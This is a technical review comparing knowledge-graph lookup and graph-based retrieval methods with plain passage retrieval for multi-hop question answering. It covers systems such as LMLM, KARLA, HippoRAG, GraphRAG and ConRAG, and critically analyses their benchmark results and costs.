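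To prepare the training text, GPT-4o marked up 1,000 documents with such calls. Smaller models trained on these documents then marked up a three-billion-token collection of Wikipedia text, producing 54.6 million triples.

Training then left the fetched values out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_t$ after reading the text before it. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in a fetched value and 1 for all others. The model therefore learns to write the call and to use the date that comes back, but training doesn't reward it for memorising the date.

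The approach, called LMLM, greatly improved FactScore, the percentage of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. The standard models in the table were trained on the same text without the lookups.

| Model design and size | Standard | LMLM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Llama 2, 176 million | 10.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 14.4 | 23.9 |
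| Llama 2, 382 million | 14.0 | 31.9 |

The ordinary Llama 2 7B, about 18 times the size of the largest model in the table, scored 34.0. When the researchers switched off the database, the 382-million-parameter LMLM fell to 12.8, so its gain came from the lookups.

The LMLM did better than passage retrieval on one test and worse on another. Zhao and colleagues gave a GPT-2 model the four most relevant Wikipedia articles for each prompt. It scored 20.1 on FactScore, while an LMLM of the same size scored 23.9. But on T-REx, a test of filling in a missing fact, the GPT-2 model scored 75.8% and the LMLM scored 58.7%. The two models may have been trained differently, because the baseline scores in this comparison match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, not the version trained at Cornell.

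None of these tests requires a chain of lookups, so the reported gains show only that small models can find and use single facts. Zhao and colleagues place multi-hop reasoning outside the method's current scope and consider passage retrieval better suited to it. The format would still allow chaining, since a model could look up the director of Jaws, which would add "Steven Spielberg" to its text, and then look up his birthplace.

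The lookups also allow inexact matches. The program compares the embedding of a query with those of the stored entries and accepts the closest entry if the similarity is at least 0.6. This lets "date of birth" match "birth date", but it can fetch the wrong fact.

### Later versions of the same idea

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) took pretrained Qwen3 models and trained them to query YAGO, an existing general knowledge graph with 109 million facts. Each relation has its own special token, so a model can't invent a relation that the database lacks.

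On new text, the models named the right entity in more than 99% of their queries but the right relation in only 87% to 91%. If errors were independent, a chain of three queries at 91% accuracy each would succeed about 75% of the time.

Crespin and colleagues also tested whether corrections take effect in KARLA. They replaced all the facts about each of 400 entities with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population and area. KARLA gave the new value 96.1% of the time. A model with the same changed facts in its prompt did so 87.3% of the time overall, but only 77.8% of the time for the most famous entities, for which it often gave the value it had memorized in training. KARLA avoids this because a program inserts the value directly into the text.

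When the database has no matching fact, KARLA falls back on the model's memory. It marks which values came from the database, so a reader can tell them from recalled ones. When several values match, it picks one at random. That works for mentioning one of Elvis Presley's awards, but in a chain of lookups, it could send the next one to the wrong person. Crespin and colleagues leave multi-hop queries to future work.

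Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drop triples entirely in *Co-LMLM*, another Cornell project. They argue that too many facts don't fit into a triple and that small differences in wording can make a written query fail. Their model searches with a vector taken from its internal state, and the store returns a short piece of text. With 360 million parameters, it answered 46.5% of the questions in PopQA, a test about obscure entities, compared with 26.6% for a version that used triples. The two versions tied on T-REx.

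This improves single lookups but makes it harder for a program to run a chain of lookups, because the entries have no relation names to join on. Most of the PopQA errors that Feldman and colleagues examined came from fetching the wrong entry, a mistake that exact matching is meant to prevent.

*KG-Hopper* (2026), by contrast, trains a model to follow multi-hop chains. Training uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for querying a knowledge graph, for reasoning and for the final answer. The model chooses the next entity or relation after seeing what the last query returned. It can also fill a gap in the graph from memory. This may let it complete the chain, but that hop then loses the guarantee of an exact lookup.

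### Knowledge Objects

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) tests two-hop questions, but only 19 of them. Its system stores each fact as a "Knowledge Object", a triple with a note of its source. A small model, Claude Haiku, extracts the entity and relation from a question. A program converts them into a key, which is always the same for the same text, and fetches whatever is stored under that key. A larger model, Claude Sonnet, then writes the answer.

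The 19 questions concerned 500 invented facts about drugs. One asked for the potency of the drug that inhibits two particular proteins.

| Facts available | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 19 |
| All 500 in the prompt | 6 of 19 (31.6%) |
| Fetched as Knowledge Objects | 15 of 19 (78.9%) |

With so few questions, the true success rate could be from about 15% to 54% with all the facts in the prompt, and from about 57% to 91% with lookup. Lookup's advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The lookup system still relies on the model to split each question into its two hops, and all four of the system's errors came from incorrect splits.

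Zahn and Chana attribute the low score when all the facts are in the prompt to the difficulty of picking two facts out of hundreds of similar ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 found single facts almost perfectly in prompts with up to 7,000 of them. The direction of the question may also matter, because a model has to check many drugs to find one from the proteins it inhibits. The keys don't solve this by themselves, since each one starts from the drug, so the system would need a second index that starts from the protein.

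They also don't report how passage retrieval did on the two-hop questions. On ordinary single facts, both it and Knowledge Objects were 100% accurate for stores of up to 10,000 facts. Among nearly identical documents, passage retrieval ranked the right one first only 20% of the time. Matching on keys raised this to 100%.

Keys help here only if they include whatever distinguishes the documents. In one of the paper's examples, trials from 2019, 2020 and 2021 give three different potencies for the same drug and protein. A key made from only the drug and protein would be the same for all three, so the key also has to identify the trial.

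The lookup can also fail because of a question's wording. The system missed 20% of oddly phrased questions, such as one that asked for a drug's "Ki value" against a protein when the store had the relation under a slightly different name. But with 7,000 facts, a question cost about $0.002 with lookup, compared with $0.57 when every fact was put in the prompt.

### Questions as graph queries

Larger knowledge graphs usually have a query language of their own. One of the most common is Cypher, in which the earlier query about Jaws would look roughly like this:

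`MATCH (:Film {name: 'Jaws'})-[:director]->(x)-[:birthplace]->(y)-[:state]->(z) RETURN z.name`

Boer, Roth and Kramer (2025), in *Autofocus Retrieval*, have a model write such queries and then relax them when names are ambiguous. Their example is a request for 2015 molecular biology research from "a Miami uni". The query requires an author who worked at the university and wrote a paper in that field and year, but "Miami uni" could be the University of Miami, Miami University or Miami Dade College.

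The system, AF-Retriever, starts with the closest match for each name. If too few papers meet all the conditions, it adds the next closest matches until it has enough candidates or reaches a limit. In the example, the University of Miami yields no papers, but adding Miami University yields several. This compensates for many unmerged or misspelled names, but it can also return results for the wrong entity. A user who meant the University of Miami should have learned that it had no such papers.

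AF-Retriever adds some candidates from an ordinary vector search, and a language model then ranks the top 20. Boer and colleagues tested it on three collections that combine a graph with text. The table shows how often the first result was correct.

| Method | Medicine | Academic papers | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 15% | 32% | 42% |
| Graph query, with results ranked by similarity | 31% | 52% | 15% |
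| Both | 34% | 60% | 36% |
| Both, with a model ordering the top 20 | 46% | 79% | 61% |

The graph query was much better than vector search for medicine and academic papers, where many questions depend on relations. It was much worse for products, where the useful information is often in customer reviews. In all three collections, the largest gain over the combined graph and vector searches came from having a model read the candidates, which is not exact lookup.

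The model, GPT OSS 120B, wrote valid Cypher every time on the medical questions, but when Boer and colleagues checked 50 of its queries by hand, 78% had the right meaning, 12% were too broad and 8% were wrong. A query that is too broad may still return the right answer among others, so it does less harm than one with a wrong condition.

Errors in translating questions into queries add to the failures caused by gaps in the store. If 78% of queries were right and 73% of three-hop chains were complete, exact lookup alone would answer about 57% of questions, assuming the two kinds of failure were independent. That may be why AF-Retriever doesn't rely on the graph alone.

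Newer models can correct a query after seeing what it returns. *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) compares having a model search Wikidata as an ordinary agent with having it write code that makes the lookups. When writing code, GPT-6 Luna answered 19 multi-hop questions correctly instead of 9, and Qwen3.8-27B answered 28 instead of 20.

A program can check far more possibilities than a model can request one at a time. GPT-6 Luna's code made 15,575 lookups per multi-hop question, compared with 13 when the model worked as an agent, but the model used only about 15% more tokens with code. Most of the improvement came from reaching the right entity more often. After reaching it, GPT-6 Luna answered correctly only about half the time and Qwen3.8-27B about three-quarters of the time, whether they searched with code or as agents.

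## Retrieving passages along a graph

Graph retrieval uses links only to find passages, and a language model then answers from the original text. This keeps the details that exact lookup loses, although a wrong or missing triple can still cause the search to return the wrong passages.

### The passage that doesn't resemble the question

One MuSiQue question is "In which district was Alhandra born?" Alhandra is a Portuguese footballer. One passage gives his birthplace as Vila Franca de Xira, and another places that town in the Lisbon District. The second passage doesn't mention Alhandra, the only name in the question.

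Dense retrieval compares each passage with the question separately. It easily finds the passage about Alhandra, but the one about the town has to outrank every other passage about a district. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for this question, the retriever ColBERTv2 ranked Alhandra's passage first, followed by two unrelated ones. Across 1,000 MuSiQue questions, ColBERTv2's top five results contained 49% of the needed passages, but included every needed passage for only 16% of questions.

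Newer embedding models do better. In a later test by Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (*From RAG to Memory*, 2025), NV-Embed-v2 retrieved 70% of the needed passages. But for "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?", its top results after Hort's own page were passages about Horton Park in Minnesota and the English county of Hertfordshire, not the needed passage about Montebello, New York.

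A second search for the town would solve this, but each extra search takes time and another call to the model. Graph retrieval is meant to find both passages in one search.

### GraphRAG and LightRAG

Microsoft's GraphRAG, which Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Local to Global*, uses a graph for a different purpose. It prepares a collection of documents in four steps:

1. A language model reads each piece of text and lists its entities and relationships, with a short description of each.
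2. A program merges entities with identical names and gives more weight to relationships that appear repeatedly.
3. An algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely linked entities, and divides those into smaller communities.
4. The model summarises each community, starting with the smallest and building up to the larger ones.

To answer a question, the model writes a partial answer from each batch of summaries and rates how useful that answer is from 0 to 100. It then combines the most useful partial answers into one.

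GraphRAG's summaries suit questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?", and Edge and colleagues tested it on such questions. The summaries are less suited to multi-hop questions, because a detail such as a footballer's birthplace may be lost over several rounds of summarising. GraphRAG also has a "local" mode, which scored an F1 of 38.5 on MuSiQue in the 2025 test, compared with 45.7 for plain dense retrieval with NV-Embed-v2.

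LightRAG also builds a graph from extracted triples but doesn't summarise communities. According to *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), LightRAG finds the entities and relations that best match a question, adds their neighbours in the graph, cuts the result to a fixed length and attaches the source passages. The neighbours can include a bridge entity such as Vila Franca de Xira.

### Spreading weight from the question's entities

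HippoRAG is designed for questions that require a chain of facts. In advance, a language model extracts triples from every passage, and a program links phrases with very similar embeddings, since they may name the same thing. When a question arrives, the model picks out the named entities in it, and an algorithm called personalised PageRank spreads weight from them through the graph.

Imagine someone walking at random along the links and regularly jumping back to the entity in the question. The weight of a node is the long-run probability of finding the walker there, as *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains. For node $i$ it is

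$$p_i = \alpha s_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{p_j}{\deg(j)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of jumping back at each step, $s_i$ is the share of jumps that land on node $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\deg(j)$ is the number of links node $j$ has. HippoRAG sets $\alpha$ to 0.5.

This example uses a small graph with five of the nodes from the Alhandra passages. All jumps go back to Alhandra, so $s$ is 1 for his node and 0 for the others.

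| Node | Linked to | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Alhandra | Vila Franca de Xira, Portuguese | 0.606 |
| Vila Franca de Xira | Alhandra, Lisbon District, Tagus River | 0.182 |
| Portuguese | Alhandra | 0.152 |
| Lisbon District | Vila Franca de Xira | 0.030 |
| Tagus River | Vila Franca de Xira | 0.030 |

These weights come from two equations, where $A$ is Alhandra's weight and $V$ is the town's. Half of each node's weight flows to its neighbors in equal shares, so "Portuguese" gets $A/4$, and the district and the river get $V/6$ each. The town gets $A/4$ from Alhandra and $V/12$ back from each of the other two, so $V = A/4 + V/6$, which gives $V = 0.3A$. Alhandra gets 0.5 from the jumps, half the weight of "Portuguese" and a sixth of the town's, so $A = 0.5 + 0.125A + 0.05A$, which gives $A \approx 0.606$.

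HippoRAG then scores each passage by adding up the weights of the phrases in it. If each phrase is counted once, the passage about the town scores 0.24. A passage that contains only "Portuguese" scores 0.15, and a passage about a district in India scores zero, however much it resembles the question. In the real run, HippoRAG ranked the two needed passages first. The next three, about Portugal, the Huguenots and East Timor, all mention the Portuguese.

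The table shows how often the top five results included every needed passage.

| Retriever | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERTv2 | 16% | 37% | 59% |
| HippoRAG | 22% | 76% | 58% |

The gain was largest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions come from links between named entities. There was no gain on HotpotQA, which isn't surprising, since many of its questions don't need two hops.

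PageRank also did better than adding neighbours. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues replaced PageRank with a little weight on the direct neighbours of the question's entities, the share of needed MuSiQue passages found fell from 52% to 39%. Using only the question's entities gave 41%.

Distant passages remain hard to reach because the walker has a $0.5^k$ chance of taking $k$ steps without jumping back, which is 25% for two steps and 6% for four.

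### Starting from triples

HippoRAG uses only the names in a question, so it ignores words like "born". HippoRAG 2, the system in the 2025 paper, compares the whole question with the stored triples. It takes the five closest and has a language model discard irrelevant ones. For the question about Erik Hort, it kept (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello) and (Erik Hort, born in, New York), and started the walk from all three names. One of them, Montebello, is the bridge entity, so matching the triple had already completed the first hop.

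HippoRAG 2 also adds the passages to the graph as nodes. Each passage starts with a small weight based on its similarity to the question, which combines dense retrieval with the graph search. The table shows the share of needed passages in the top five when all three methods used NV-Embed-v2.

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval alone | 69.7% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
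| HippoRAG | 53.2% | 90.4% | 77.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 74.7% | 90.4% | 96.3% |

The original HippoRAG did much worse than dense retrieval on MuSiQue in this comparison, so its earlier lead depended on being compared with a weaker retriever. HippoRAG 2's five-point lead in retrieval raised the F1 score of the final answers by about three points, from 45.7 to 48.6.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 questions for which HippoRAG 2 missed at least one needed passage. In 18 of them, the model had discarded every triple, and the system fell back on dense retrieval. In half of the questions, 50% or more of the starting entities appeared in the needed passages, but the graph search still failed. A third were four-hop questions, which make up about a sixth of MuSiQue. Distance in the graph may explain some of this, but a four-hop question also needs four passages to be among the five retrieved.

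### Paths between two known entities

ConRAG, a system from September 2026, looks for the connection between two entities that the user already knows. *CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What links Marzuki Alie to 15 February 1942?" The link is Palembang, where Alie, an Indonesian politician, was born and where a battle took place on that date.

ConRAG's graph has no relation labels. A program collects words and capitalised phrases that appear in at least two documents, and a language model decides which are real names. Every document then gets a link to each name it contains. At question time, ConRAG works as follows:

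1. A model identifies the two entities in the question.
2. Dense retrieval finds documents that mention either entity.
3. A program searches for paths from one group of documents to the other, moving between documents that share a name. A path can contain up to five documents.
4. It ranks the paths by the average similarity of their documents to the question.
5. A model reads the documents from the best paths, along with those from step 2, and explains the connection.

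The average similarity may still penalise a bridge document that doesn't resemble the question. But that document is now ranked only against others that help connect the two entities, instead of against the whole collection.

Bänziger and colleagues rewrote chain questions from MuSiQue to name only the first entity and the answer. They measured the share of bridge entities a response mentioned, the share of reference links it reproduced (chain recall), and the share of its own links that matched the reference (chain precision).

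| Score on MuSiQue | ConRAG | HippoRAG 2 | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entities | 71.2% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Chain recall | 29.5% | 23.3% | 19.6% |
| Chain precision | 34.3% | 36.4% | 27.4% |

ConRAG found more of each chain than HippoRAG 2, but a slightly smaller share of the links it gave were correct. The 2.1-point gap in precision is larger than the standard deviation of either score across the three samples of questions (1.1 points for ConRAG and 1.7 for HippoRAG 2), but with so few samples it could still be chance. Long chains remained difficult for ConRAG, which named 37% of the bridges on four-hop questions but reproduced only 4% of the links.

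These scores are too low in absolute terms, because only one chain per question counts as correct. For example, a chain from Mickey Mouse to Walt Disney through Ub Iwerks, who helped create the character, is marked wrong because the reference chain goes through Minnie Mouse. When the researchers checked 80 of ConRAG's alternative chains, the retrieved documents supported 70 of them. HippoRAG 2 also produced many valid alternatives, so accepting alternatives from both systems wouldn't change the ranking.

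Finding a path between two known entities is easier than finding an unknown answer. ConRAG can discard any path that doesn't reach the second entity, but it can't do this when that entity is the answer. In a two-hop chain, each needed document should also mention one of the two entities in the question, so neither document is hidden as the passage about Vila Franca de Xira was. About 61% of the MuSiQue questions in this test had two hops.

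All the systems received both entities, but only ConRAG was designed to use them this way. The rewritten questions also left out relation words such as "born", which HippoRAG 2 relies on to match triples. ConRAG's lead therefore doesn't show that it would beat HippoRAG 2 on ordinary multi-hop questions.

### The cost of building the graph

Bänziger and colleagues also counted the language-model tokens that each system used to index about 26,300 MuSiQue documents.

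| System | Total tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|
| ConRAG | 3.9 million | 150 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 29.7 million | 1,130 |
| LightRAG | 263 million | 10,000 |

ConRAG uses so few tokens because its model reads a list of candidate names rather than the documents. HippoRAG 2 and LightRAG both have a model read every document to extract triples. GraphRAG uses more tokens than either. On a smaller MuSiQue collection, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured about 13,000 tokens per passage for GraphRAG, 7,400 for LightRAG and 1,050 for HippoRAG 2.

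ConRAG used roughly one-eighth as many tokens as HippoRAG 2, but it may not have saved any money in this test. It filtered names with GPT-4o, while the other two systems indexed with GPT-4o-mini, which costs less than a tenth as much per token. A cheaper model might have filtered the names just as well.

The cost of indexing hardly matters for a small collection. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues indexed 11,656 passages with GPT-4o-mini for less than $2. The cost matters more for collections that contain millions of documents or change often. LightRAG also makes each question more expensive, since its prompts averaged about 7,500 tokens, compared with about 2,250 for ConRAG and HippoRAG 2.

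### Does the graph need relation labels?

ConRAG's result suggests that a graph without relation labels can help find passages, at least when both ends of the chain are known. In *LinearRAG*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such a graph on ordinary questions, where the answer is not given. They argue that extracting relations introduces errors. An extractor could, for example, turn "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" into a triple stating that he did.

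LinearRAG uses ordinary software to find names and links each one to the sentences and passages that contain it, so indexing needs no language-model tokens. It then spreads weight from the names in the question through sentences that resemble the question. If $a^t$ lists the weights of all entities after $t$ rounds, then

$$a^t = \max\left(M^\top(\sigma \odot M a^{t-1}),\; a^{t-1}\right).$$

The matrix $M$ records which sentences mention which entities, and $\sigma$ holds each sentence's similarity to the question. Multiplying by $M$ passes weight from entities to sentences, $\odot$ multiplies each sentence's weight by its similarity, and $M^\top$ passes the result back to the entities. The maximum stops an entity from losing weight it already has. LinearRAG drops entities with low weights after each round and finally ranks passages by personalised PageRank.

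To find the nationality of the husband of Beatrice I, Countess of Burgundy, LinearRAG goes from Beatrice to Frederick Barbarossa through a sentence about their marriage, then to Germany through a sentence about his election as king. Zhuang and colleagues attribute HippoRAG 2's failure on the same question to a missing triple for the marriage.

On MuSiQue, 33.9% of LinearRAG's responses contained the right answer, compared with 31.0% for HippoRAG 2. With 1,000 questions, that difference could be chance. LinearRAG's lead over HippoRAG 2 was clearer on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 70.2% to 62.7%, though the original HippoRAG reached 66.1%. At the least, LinearRAG did about as well without extracting any relations.

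HippoRAG's PageRank ignores the labels, which makes this less surprising. Weight flows from Alhandra to "Portuguese" as easily as to his birthplace, even though the question asks where he was born.

Relation words still help in choosing where to start. HippoRAG 2 found 75% of the needed MuSiQue passages when it matched the whole question against triples, but only 54% when it matched just the names in the question. LinearRAG gets similar information by comparing the question with whole sentences. Relations therefore seem useful for retrieval, but they can stay in the text. A program that runs exact lookups still needs them as labels, because it can't distinguish a birthplace from a place of death if the graph records only that a person and a town appear in the same sentence.

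No experiment here removes only the relation labels. ConRAG and LinearRAG also find names and search the graph differently from HippoRAG 2, so we can't tell how much of either result comes from leaving out relations.

### Hubs and empty connections

Some entities, such as large countries, appear in so many documents that they link almost everything. A name that appears in 1,000 documents connects about 500,000 pairs of them. In the small Alhandra graph, suppose "Portuguese" also linked to 99 more nodes with no other links. Its weight would rise from 0.152 to 0.175 and the town's would fall from 0.182 to 0.158, so "Portuguese" would outrank the town, which is the bridge entity.

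HippoRAG gives less starting weight to entities in the question that appear in many passages, but weight can still flow into a hub like "Portuguese" later. ConRAG ignores the most widely shared tenth of entities when it searches for paths. *LiteRAG* (2026) penalises hubs rather than ignoring them, and reports that this is one of the main reasons it uses fewer tokens.

Removing hubs can also remove the right path. ConRAG can't pass through a country that exceeds its limit, even if that country is the correct link. Keeping more hubs let ConRAG find more of the needed documents, but the gain became small while search time rose sharply.

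A path can also connect two things without explaining how they are related. One example in ConRAG's prompt links Zubly Cemetery to Richland County. The cemetery is in South Carolina, whose capital, Columbia, borders Forest Acres, which is in Richland County. Every link is true, but the same path would exist for any cemetery in the state.

The link between Marzuki Alie and 15 February 1942 is similar. The battle happened in his birthplace 13 years before he was born in 1955. ConRAG gets credit for this chain because it matches the reference. With HippoRAG 2, which hadn't retrieved the document about the battle, the model answered that there was no meaningful connection, an answer many users would probably prefer.

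ConRAG's prompt includes the warning that "a shared word is not itself a relationship", which leaves the model to judge whether a path means anything. The chain scores don't test that judgement, because they measure how many links match, not whether the chain answers a question anyone would ask.

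## Controlled comparisons of structured and unstructured help

The developers of a graph retrieval system usually run the tests that compare it with plain retrieval, and their choices can decide the winner. HippoRAG, for example, found more of the needed MuSiQue passages than ColBERTv2 but fewer than the newer NV-Embed-v2. Before crediting a gain to the graph, researchers have to keep several other things the same:

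- The model. A stronger model may answer correctly from worse passages, or from memory.
- The corpus. A passage is easier to find among 10,000 others than among millions.
- The retrieval budget. "Ten results" can mean ten short passages in one system and ten entities with long descriptions in another, so it is better to count tokens.
- The prompt. Worked examples, or permission to search again, may help as much as a graph does.
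- The scoring. Some measures favour long answers.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares eight retrieval settings and controls well for the corpus. All eight use one collection, and every graph comes from the same passages that plain retrieval searches.

### Triples, summaries and plain text

In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) kept most of these things the same. They split documents into chunks of about 256 tokens, used one embedding model throughout and generated the answers with Llama 3.1 8B. They built the graphs with GPT-4o-mini.

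One of their question sets, MultiHop-RAG, is about news articles. Its inference questions require the model to identify something from clues in several articles. Comparison questions are about how reports differ, and temporal questions are about how things changed over time. The articles don't answer the null questions, so the correct response is that there isn't enough information. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

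| Method | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Null | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 55.8 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 | 41.2 |
| Triples and their source text | 67.4 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 97.3 | 48.5 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 | 69.0 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 91.5 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 | 70.3 |

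Local search, which retrieves entities, their neighbours and low-level community summaries, beat plain retrieval by two points overall. Most of its advantage came from temporal questions. On inference questions, plain retrieval did better than every graph system in the table.

The null questions, which the model should decline to answer, complicate the overall scores. Triples alone did best on them, probably because the model so often had nothing to answer with. With global search, which retrieves only high-level summaries, the model answered about four in five of them. Judging by the overall scores, about 12% of the questions are null. Leaving them out would widen local search's lead over plain retrieval from two points to about four.

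Reducing the text to triples lowered the score by 26 points. Han and colleagues traced a similar loss on HotpotQA to missing answers. The graph contained only 65.8% of the answer entities, and the search missed many of those, so the retrieved triples contained the answer for just 39.2% of questions, compared with 88.6% for plain chunks. Attaching the source text raised the figure to 69.8%, still much lower than for plain retrieval, because a system can attach text only to the triples it finds.

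### The same amount of text

In that comparison, plain retrieval and local search each returned ten results, but those from local search totaled 9,770 tokens and those from plain retrieval only 3,631. Han and colleagues therefore ran another test, with Llama 3.1 70B writing the answers, in which plain retrieval returned enough chunks to match the length of local search's results.

| Method | Comparison | Temporal | Overall |
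|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, ten chunks | 56.3 | 25.7 | 65.8 |
| Plain retrieval, as much text as local search | 59.6 | 43.7 | 71.0 |
| Local search, graph built by GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 49.1 | 71.2 |
| Local search, graph built by GPT-4o | 66.6 | 58.5 | 75.1 |

The extra text improved plain retrieval by 5.2 points, which is almost all of local search's original 5.4-point lead. The cheaper graph kept a clear lead only on temporal questions, where its advantage shrank from 23 points to about five.

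The graph built by GPT-4o did better, but Han and colleagues don't report how much text it supplied. When the 8B model wrote the answers, however, the GPT-4o graph scored slightly lower than the cheaper one (68.7 against 69.0), so a better graph may help only a model strong enough to use it.

Input length also makes it hard to judge combinations of the two methods. Giving the 70B model the results of both plain retrieval and local search improved on the better method by 6.4%, but it made the input much longer. Choosing one method for each question gained only 1.1%.

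Scoring can mislead too, especially when another language model compares two answers. Edge and colleagues used such a judge in their original tests of GraphRAG. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two meeting summaries was more comprehensive, it chose local search's summary 97% of the time when that summary came first, but plain retrieval's 88% of the time when the order was reversed. The newer GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to the order and preferred plain retrieval's summary 72% of the time, averaged over both orders.

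*How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) corrects for such biases and allows ties. It still rates graph systems as more comprehensive, which GPT-5.4 did not do in the meeting test. According to the paper, however, an answer can "win" by being only slightly better.

### Novels and medical guidelines

*When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that graphs may show little benefit because the usual questions are too simple. It offers a harder benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, based on old novels and medical guidelines. Its questions range from looking up a fact to explaining how several events relate. The scores below show accuracy on those two kinds of question, with GPT-4o-mini as the model.

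| Method | Novels, lookup | Novels, reasoning | Medicine, lookup | Medicine, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, with results reranked | 60.9 | 42.9 | 64.7 | 58.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 66.3 | 62.0 |
| HippoRAG | 52.9 | 38.5 | 56.1 | 55.9 |
| LightRAG | 58.6 | 49.1 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| GraphRAG | 49.3 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 47.0 |

HippoRAG 2 beat plain retrieval by more than ten points on reasoning about novels. Its prompts averaged 1,008 tokens, compared with 879 for plain retrieval, so length can't explain much of the lead. This is some of the best evidence for graph retrieval, but on the medical questions the lead was only about three points.

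The way Xiang and colleagues wrote the questions may have favoured graphs. They extracted entities and relations from the text, then generated questions from the connections among them. A retrieval system that extracts similar connections has an advantage on these questions that it might not have on questions from ordinary readers.

Retrieving more evidence didn't always make answers more accurate. On the reasoning questions about novels, the original HippoRAG retrieved 88% of the needed evidence and plain retrieval 64%, yet HippoRAG's answers were less accurate. Much of what it retrieved was irrelevant. Zhuang and colleagues found the same trade-off on GraphRAG-Bench, where graph systems scored 37% to 55% for relevance and plain retrieval scored 63%.

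### Search agents with and without a graph

In those tests, most systems had one chance to search. An agent can read the name of a bridge entity and then search for it, which might make a graph unnecessary. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called RAGSearch, which compared dense retrieval with five graph systems on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and three sets of general questions that mostly need one fact.

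They tried several ways of searching, all with the small model Qwen2.5-7B:

- A single search with the original question.
- Search-o1, in which the model decides when to search and summarises what it finds.
- GraphSearch, a fixed workflow that splits the question into parts, searches for each and checks whether the evidence is sufficient. Despite its name, it also works with dense retrieval.
- Search-R1 and Graph-R1, agents trained by reinforcement learning. The first uses dense retrieval and the second a graph.

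An answer counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. The table shows average scores across the three multi-hop sets, using the best of the five graph systems for each set.

| Way of searching | Dense retrieval | Best graph system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 25.2 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 33.0 | 64.6 | 31.6 |
| Search-R1 or Graph-R1 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 25.6 |

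With a single search, the gap on the general questions was only 0.5 points. On the multi-hop questions, Fan and colleagues report that two agents that need no training narrowed the gap from 27.2 to 26.6 points on average. The gap narrowed by nearly six points with Search-o1 but widened by more than four with GraphSearch.

Even Search-o1 did not make up for the missing graph. The gap between dense retrieval and the graph systems narrowed because the graph systems' score fell from 52.4 to 46.9, while dense retrieval's score hardly changed. GraphSearch improved dense retrieval by almost eight points, but it improved the graph systems by 12.

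The effect of model size also depends on the type of question. Fan and colleagues say that larger models reduce the gap, based on an average across two multi-hop and two general question sets. The effect is less consistent when the two types are separated.

| Agent and model size | Gap on HotpotQA | Gap on MuSiQue | Average gap on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 or Graph-R1, 3B | 19.1 | 26.8 | 6.5 |
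| Search-R1 or Graph-R1, 7B | 16.0 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Search-o1, 7B | 9.0 | 19.8 | 1.2 |
| Search-o1, 32B | 6.2 | 23.4 | −0.4 |

The 32B model narrowed the gap on HotpotQA but widened it on MuSiQue. For the trained agents, most of the reduction came from general questions, where a graph helps little.

### Two different corpora

These gaps are several times as large as those in most other comparisons, possibly because the systems searched different documents. Fan and colleagues report using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for dense retrieval. For the graph systems, they used "the context of each question" as the documents, according to an appendix. In the multi-hop sets, that context is a short list of paragraphs that includes the ones needed to answer the question.

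If so, dense retrieval had to find two to four paragraphs among millions, while the graph systems searched a far smaller collection chosen to contain them. The paper doesn't say whether the graphs pooled the paragraphs from all the questions, but even a pooled collection would be tiny compared with Wikipedia. The choice may have been due to cost. Indexing cost $2.85 per million tokens with HippoRAG 2 and $13.19 with GraphRAG, so indexing three billion tokens of Wikipedia text would cost roughly $8,600 or $40,000.

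RAPTOR, one of the graph systems, groups similar passages and summarises them in a tree, without links between entities. With GraphSearch, it still scored 55.3 on MuSiQue, compared with 13.3 for dense retrieval. The four other graph systems also scored at least 46.7. Such different methods would be unlikely to all do so much better than dense retrieval unless something besides their individual structures helped them.

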